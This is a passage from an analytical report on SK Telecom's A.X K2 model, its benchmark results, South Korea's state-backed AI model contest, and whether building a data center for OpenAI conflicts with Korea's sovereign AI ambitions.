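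SK Telecom's own comparison pits A.X K2 only against other open models, most of them Chinese. A.X K2 has the best results in mathematics, including 45.8% on a very hard set called Apex, where the next best model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, gets 28.1%. It also leads on two of three Korean tests. It does less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, where it gets 27.8% against 35.9% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On BrowseComp, which tests research on the web, it comes last with 9.3%, while the best model, GLM-5.1, gets 29.1%. SK Telecom attributes the model's moderate results as an agent to limited agent training. The leading companies now compete mostly on agents. The comparison leaves out the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and A.X K2 is probably further behind those than behind Kimi.

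The ministry seems to accept that the present arrangement will not close the gap. It praised Motif for coming near the leading technology companies on hard agent and coding tests. In the same announcement, it said it was "deeply aware" of the need for a top-tier Korean model and was discussing a new kind of support with other ministries, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*. It promised details later.

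For the third round, the state is providing each team with GPUs worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), based on six months' rent. The ministry mentioned about 1,000 GPUs but did not make clear whether each team gets that many. At 1,000 per team, the rent comes to about $7 per GPU per hour. If the three teams shared them, it would be over $20, which is far too high, so each team is probably getting about 1,000. That is twice as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K2 and a sixtieth of the number it plans to install in Ulsan with Amazon Web Services.

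### The third round

SK Telecom plans to scale its next model to trillions of parameters and train it more intensively as an agent. 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* that LG also wants to compete at the largest scale, while Upstage is focusing on everyday use, partly through the web portal Daum. Which of these plans succeeds will depend partly on the scoring, which the ministry had not yet settled with the teams in August.

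서 (2026) collected several academics' proposals for changing the evaluation in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use a foreign index as a pass mark or give it at most 20 to 30% of the score, because otherwise "the national budget is optimised toward a foreign leaderboard". The 25 points it carried in the second round were already within that range. Lee would also replace impressions of usability with repeatable measurements, such as response time and running cost. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wants the ministry to set specific targets in advance, so that the losers can accept the result. Measuring running costs might suit SK Telecom, which kept A.X K2's active parameters at 33 billion to limit them. Giving more weight to agent tests would not suit the company unless its next model is much better at them.

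## Whether working with OpenAI conflicts with building home-grown models

SK Telecom plans to build a data center for OpenAI while the Korean government helps it train models meant to make Korea less dependent on companies like OpenAI. SK, the government and OpenAI treat the two projects as compatible, but critics of "sovereign AI" deals in other countries give reasons to doubt that.

### The case that they fit together

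SK presents its agreements with OpenAI as adding to Korea's own capabilities. Chey said SK's part in Stargate would help in "strengthening Korea's AI competitiveness at a national level", and SK Group called the collaboration "government-backed". The science ministry has acted on the same view by running the model contest and signing its own memorandum with OpenAI. On this account, data centers and models are different businesses. A data center earns rent whatever model its tenant runs, and Korean engineers who learn to run large GPU clusters for OpenAI can do the same for a Korean model.

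SK Telecom's executives describe a similar mix. Shortly before the OpenAI signing, its technology chief, Yang, in *[Executive Column] Proprietary AI Foundation Model*, described a strategy built on "self-reliance" and "collaboration", but the partners Yang listed were the Korean companies and universities in the consortium, with no foreign lab among them. In August 2026, Yoo, the head of its AI division, argued in *Beyond Sovereign AI Foundation Model Competition* that a company can set its own technical direction only if it builds top-tier models itself. But Yoo also described SK Telecom as an "orchestrator" that connects each request to the most suitable model. Such a company needs its own model as a safeguard but doesn't have to use it for everything.

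Kim Tae-yoon, who leads SK Telecom's model development, gave sovereignty and cost as the reasons for building A.X. According to Fierce Network's *SK Telecom's AI model push offers a blueprint for telcos seeking sovereignty*, the company still uses outside commercial and open models for some tasks.

OpenAI says it welcomes the competition. At his September 2026 press conference, Kim Kyung-hoon of OpenAI Korea said that Korea needs domestic models, and models at a range of prices. He said state investment also helps OpenAI in the long run because it trains people and builds up suppliers. OpenAI has little reason to worry about A.X K2, which is far behind its best models, and engineers trained at public expense may later build products on OpenAI's models.

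OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025), a policy paper published three weeks after the signing, proposes that Korea keep its technological independence in fields tied to national security, while businesses that need the most capable models get them from companies like OpenAI. This policy is workable, and it would also leave OpenAI most of the market.

### The case that they conflict

The first objection is that a company earning rent from OpenAI and building services on OpenAI's models has less reason to spend money on a weaker model of its own. SK Telecom could still keep A.X, but only for customers who insist on a Korean product, and use OpenAI's models everywhere else.

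The second objection is that a data center in Korea gives the country no control over the model inside it. The investor Nathan Benaich made this argument about Stargate UAE, an earlier OpenAI project abroad, in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (2025). He points out that the Emirates are spending $20 billion on a supposedly sovereign project that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. Jang, in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, similarly criticizes governments and companies in general for talking of autonomy while remaining inside an American-dominated system. The comparison with the Emirates fits the planned center well, but it fits SK Telecom as a whole less well, because the company would still have a model that OpenAI does not control.

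Korean critics have mostly worried about rented AI in general. 최 (2026), in *[최은수의 AI와 뉴비즈] 〈45〉폭탄이 된 '빌려 쓰는 AI'…'소버린 AI'가 답이다*, asks who could cut off access when the geopolitical order is unstable. Lawmakers have criticised the state project for a different reason. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October 2026, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party said it had too little to show for all the publicity, as 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*, reported. Press accounts of the session mention no question about SK Telecom's work with OpenAI, and no prominent Korean critic appears to have made the incentive argument against SK Telecom by name.

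### What sovereignty would have to cover

Part of the disagreement is over what "AI sovereignty" means. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), found that some people use the term to mean self-sufficiency, which is practically impossible, and others use it to mean more control over the parts a country buys. According to a column in the newspaper 헤럴드경제, the Korean government aims to offer the world an alternative to American and Chinese models and to keep data that bears on national security in the country.

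The planned center counts as sovereign if sovereignty means having the machines in Korea. This could help keep data in the country, but neither company has said that the center would serve Korean users.

Legal control would be harder to secure. Korean law would apply to the building and to data processed there, but OpenAI would remain an American company, bound by American orders. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised European customers that they would fight in court any order to suspend service. Meinhardt and colleagues read those promises as an admission that technical safeguards do not remove the customers' exposure to American jurisdiction. Control would also depend on who owned the center's chips, which is unsettled. SK Telecom could run A.X on them after OpenAI left if it owned them, but if OpenAI did, Korea might keep little more than the building and its power supply.

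OpenAI would also own the weights of any model it ran there. A.X K2 does much better on this third test because SK Telecom trained the weights itself and has published them, and nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded. Even so, owning a model does not free its users from their supplier. 김 reported on 5 December 2026 that the Korean defence sector is looking for ways to keep its AI systems running when the company behind them changes. Open weights make that easier because another company could take over the model, but that company would also need the tools and data SK Telecom used to adapt it for military use.

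A.X K2 still depends on American chips, and Korea has no domestic replacement for Nvidia's products at scale. American export controls on those products considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. But a chip ban would affect SK Telecom more slowly than a ban on access to OpenAI's models, which could take effect the same day. SK Telecom could keep running A.X K2 on the GPUs it has, though it would struggle to train a larger successor.

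Meinhardt and colleagues define sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, and advise governments to widen their choices without giving up access to the best models. SK Telecom's approach of working with OpenAI while building its own A.X models fits that advice, provided A.X is good enough to switch to.

### The risk of losing access to American models

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the danger is real. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, write that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra faced similar delays. They expect tighter restrictions, and think it plausible that both companies will eventually stop selling outside developers access to their most capable models. They do not say how long the interruptions lasted or whether Korean customers lost anything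 as a result, which would matter a good deal to SK Telecom. If their forecast is right, a data center in Jeolla would offer little protection, because OpenAI would run only the models there that it wanted to run and Washington allowed.

Korean companies could use open models from abroad, several of which beat A.X K2 on agent tests, but Kan and colleagues say the licences are becoming stricter. Moonshot, for example, requires any business that earns more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement before it offers Kimi K3. A lab may also stop publishing its models, and users who cannot send their data outside would then have to keep using an old one. In their view, only a country that trains its own model and runs it on its own GPUs avoids these problems completely.

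The best reply is that Korea has more to gain from close partnership than from preparing for a break. The Astra delay was evidently short, since Kim Kyung-hoon was presenting GPT-6 Astra in Seoul eight days after the SemiAnalysis article appeared. He said OpenAI was working to give the Korean government early access to its most advanced models, and that it cooperates with state bodies such as the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Samsung SDS is also a pilot partner in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Korea has some leverage because American AI companies badly need its memory chips. But Kim did not guarantee early access, and he cannot speak for the American government.

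SK Telecom's other partnerships do little to spread this risk. Anthropic, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services are all American, so one government could restrict all of them. A.X K2 spreads the risk only for work it can do, such as summarising phone calls or drafting documents on a closed military network. It would be a poor replacement for a frontier model in difficult programming or in defence against a skilled hacker.

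The government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. At the October audit the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the third round of the contest aims for a model close to the open-weight models used around the world. He wants a separate "frontier AI" project for cyber security and for problems that existing models cannot solve, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"⋯해킹 사태에는 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"(종합)*. Cyber security fits awkwardly into OpenAI's proposed division of labour, because it is a matter of national security, where OpenAI would have Korea be independent, but also a field where Korea needs the strongest models it can get.

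### GPUs, power, money and staff

SK Telecom's models and its data centers both use GPUs and electricity, but the models currently need so little that they barely compete with the data centers for either. At the power per GPU planned for Ulsan, the 512 GPUs that trained A.X K2 would draw less than one megawatt, while SK Horizon alone is building about 180 megawatts of data center capacity.

The infrastructure business has supported model-building. Kan and colleagues report that in the first round of the contest, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and gave them to the other three teams. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on GPUs it had obtained itself, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*, although every team also received state help with data.

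Kim Tae-yoon told Fierce Network that one of the model team's biggest challenges was getting stable training and high performance from limited time and computing power. He did not attribute these limits to the data center business, and they may just reflect the contest's six-month rounds and how much SK Telecom was willing to spend.

Training a model costs far less than building the planned data center. The final training run of A.X K2 took about 860,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $6 million at roughly $7 an hour, the rental rate implied by the state's support for the third round. Experiments, data and salaries cost extra, but Kan and colleagues put all the computing for Motif's third model, including experiments, at about $15 million. The planned center would cost an estimated $1 billion. A small saving on a data center could therefore pay for a model like A.X K2 many times over.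 If SK Telecom ever stops training models, a shortage of capital is unlikely to be the main reason.

A conflict is more likely later, over capacity that SK Telecom has already promised to a customer. Kan and colleagues expect much of Korea's new data center capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. They still see an advantage for Korea, which could use some of those machines for its own models if necessary. But long customer contracts limit that option. SK Telecom needs them to raise money for the buildings, and a GPU under contract to OpenAI is not available to a Korean model unless the contract allows it or the state intervenes. SK Telecom would also lose rent on any machines it kept in reserve.

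It is not publicly known whether the two businesses compete for staff. Much of the work requires different people, but both would benefit from engineers who can keep thousands of GPUs running efficiently. No dispute over these engineers has become public.

SK Group may have a sharper conflict of interest that doesn't involve OpenAI. Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia has probably secured favourable HBM prices from SK hynix for 2027, as part of a wider relationship that includes SK Telecom's planned AI factories. Neither Nvidia nor SK hynix has confirmed such terms. If the estimate is right, SK hynix shareholders are paying for part of SK Telecom's access to GPUs.

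### Which models SK uses

SK Telecom's consumer assistant, A. (pronounced "A-dot"), began running on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud in late 2023, long before the memorandum. Microsoft (2025) lists GPT-4.1 and its smaller version as the assistant's main models for reasoning and conversation. The assistant grew from about 1.1 million monthly users to more than 10 million by 2025. SungWon Han, a lead developer at SK Telecom, said the company chose the models for their ability in Korean, though it had to fine-tune them for accuracy. This is awkward for SK Telecom because its own models are supposed to have their main advantage in Korean.

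A.X now powers at least some of the assistant's new features. In July 2026 SK Telecom said it had added a lightweight version of A.X K2 to its A. assistant. The model suggests appointments and tasks based on users' phone calls, and it summarises notes. It also powers A. Biz, an office assistant that gathers information and writes reports. These are mostly narrow tasks that a small, cheap model can do well. SK Telecom does not appear to have announced that A.X has replaced OpenAI's models for general conversation in the assistant.

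There is less evidence from within SK Group. SK hynix already uses a version of SK Telecom's A.X K2 model, and SK Innovation, SK AX and SK Broadband have stated in writing that they intend to try the model. SK may also adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, but it has not published usage figures for either product, so outsiders cannot tell which one its employees rely on more.

The state is creating demand for A.X. On 28 August 2026 the science ministry chose consortia led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT to provide "AI for All", a service open to everyone in Korea. SK Telecom will build its version on A.X K2 and other Korean models, according to *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지…SKT, 정부 AI 사업서 '존재감'* (안, 2026). Users should be able to ask it through an app, by phone or by text message to make calls and bookings for them. The company planned a trial version for October and a full launch by the end of the year.

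So A.X is strongest in public projects, defence and SK's own companies, while OpenAI's models were central to SK Telecom's most popular AI product, at least until late 2025. This roughly fits the incentive argument. But OpenAI's models were also better and available earlier, which explains the pattern without any rent from a data center. Evidence from the past year cannot show which explanation is right, because the data center does not exist yet and OpenAI is not yet paying to use it. A better test will come if SK Telecom loses its place in the state project and has to decide whether to keep training large models with its own money.

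### Anthropic and the other American labs

SK Telecom has worked with several American labs, including OpenAI. In 2023 it agreed with Deutsche Telekom to develop a language model for telecom companies, mainly for customer service. They planned to work with Anthropic and Meta, whose models at the time were Claude 2 and Llama 2, and to show a first version in early 2024, according to Fulde's *SK Telecom and Deutsche Telekom develop LLM for telcos*. In June 2024 the two companies and three other operators were still signing the joint venture agreement that would fund the work (Deutsche Telekom, 2024).

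SK Telecom's stake in Anthropic has become much more valuable. The company invested $100 million in 2023 and bought another 157,189 shares for about 134 billion won ($100 million) in the first half of 2026 (성, 2026, *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*). Chief executive Jung Jae-hun said SK Telecom was able to invest again because it had been an early investor (안, 2026, *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것*). SK Telecom valued the holding at 3.5 trillion won in its accounts at the end of June (전, 2026, *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*).

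Anthropic listed its shares in New York in November. SK Telecom is considering selling its stake, which was worth about $3.75 billion at the first day's closing price, according to Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO*. 정 (2026), in *[앤스로픽, 상장] SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조..."지분 매도 없다. 협력 목적 커*, reported that SK Telecom said in October that it would not sell and held the shares largely for cooperation. It probably cannot sell before mid-May 2027, when an analyst at Yuanta Securities expects the restriction on early investors to end, according to 성 (2026), in *[특징주] SKT, 앤트로픽 상장 후 차익 매물⋯8%대 '급락'*.

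The shares give SK Telecom a financial interest in the success of Anthropic, whose models compete with both OpenAI's and SK Telecom's. They could also pay for a great deal of model training or a few data centers. But the same analyst puts the stake at less than 0.5% of Anthropic, far too little to give SK Telecom a say in who may use Claude.
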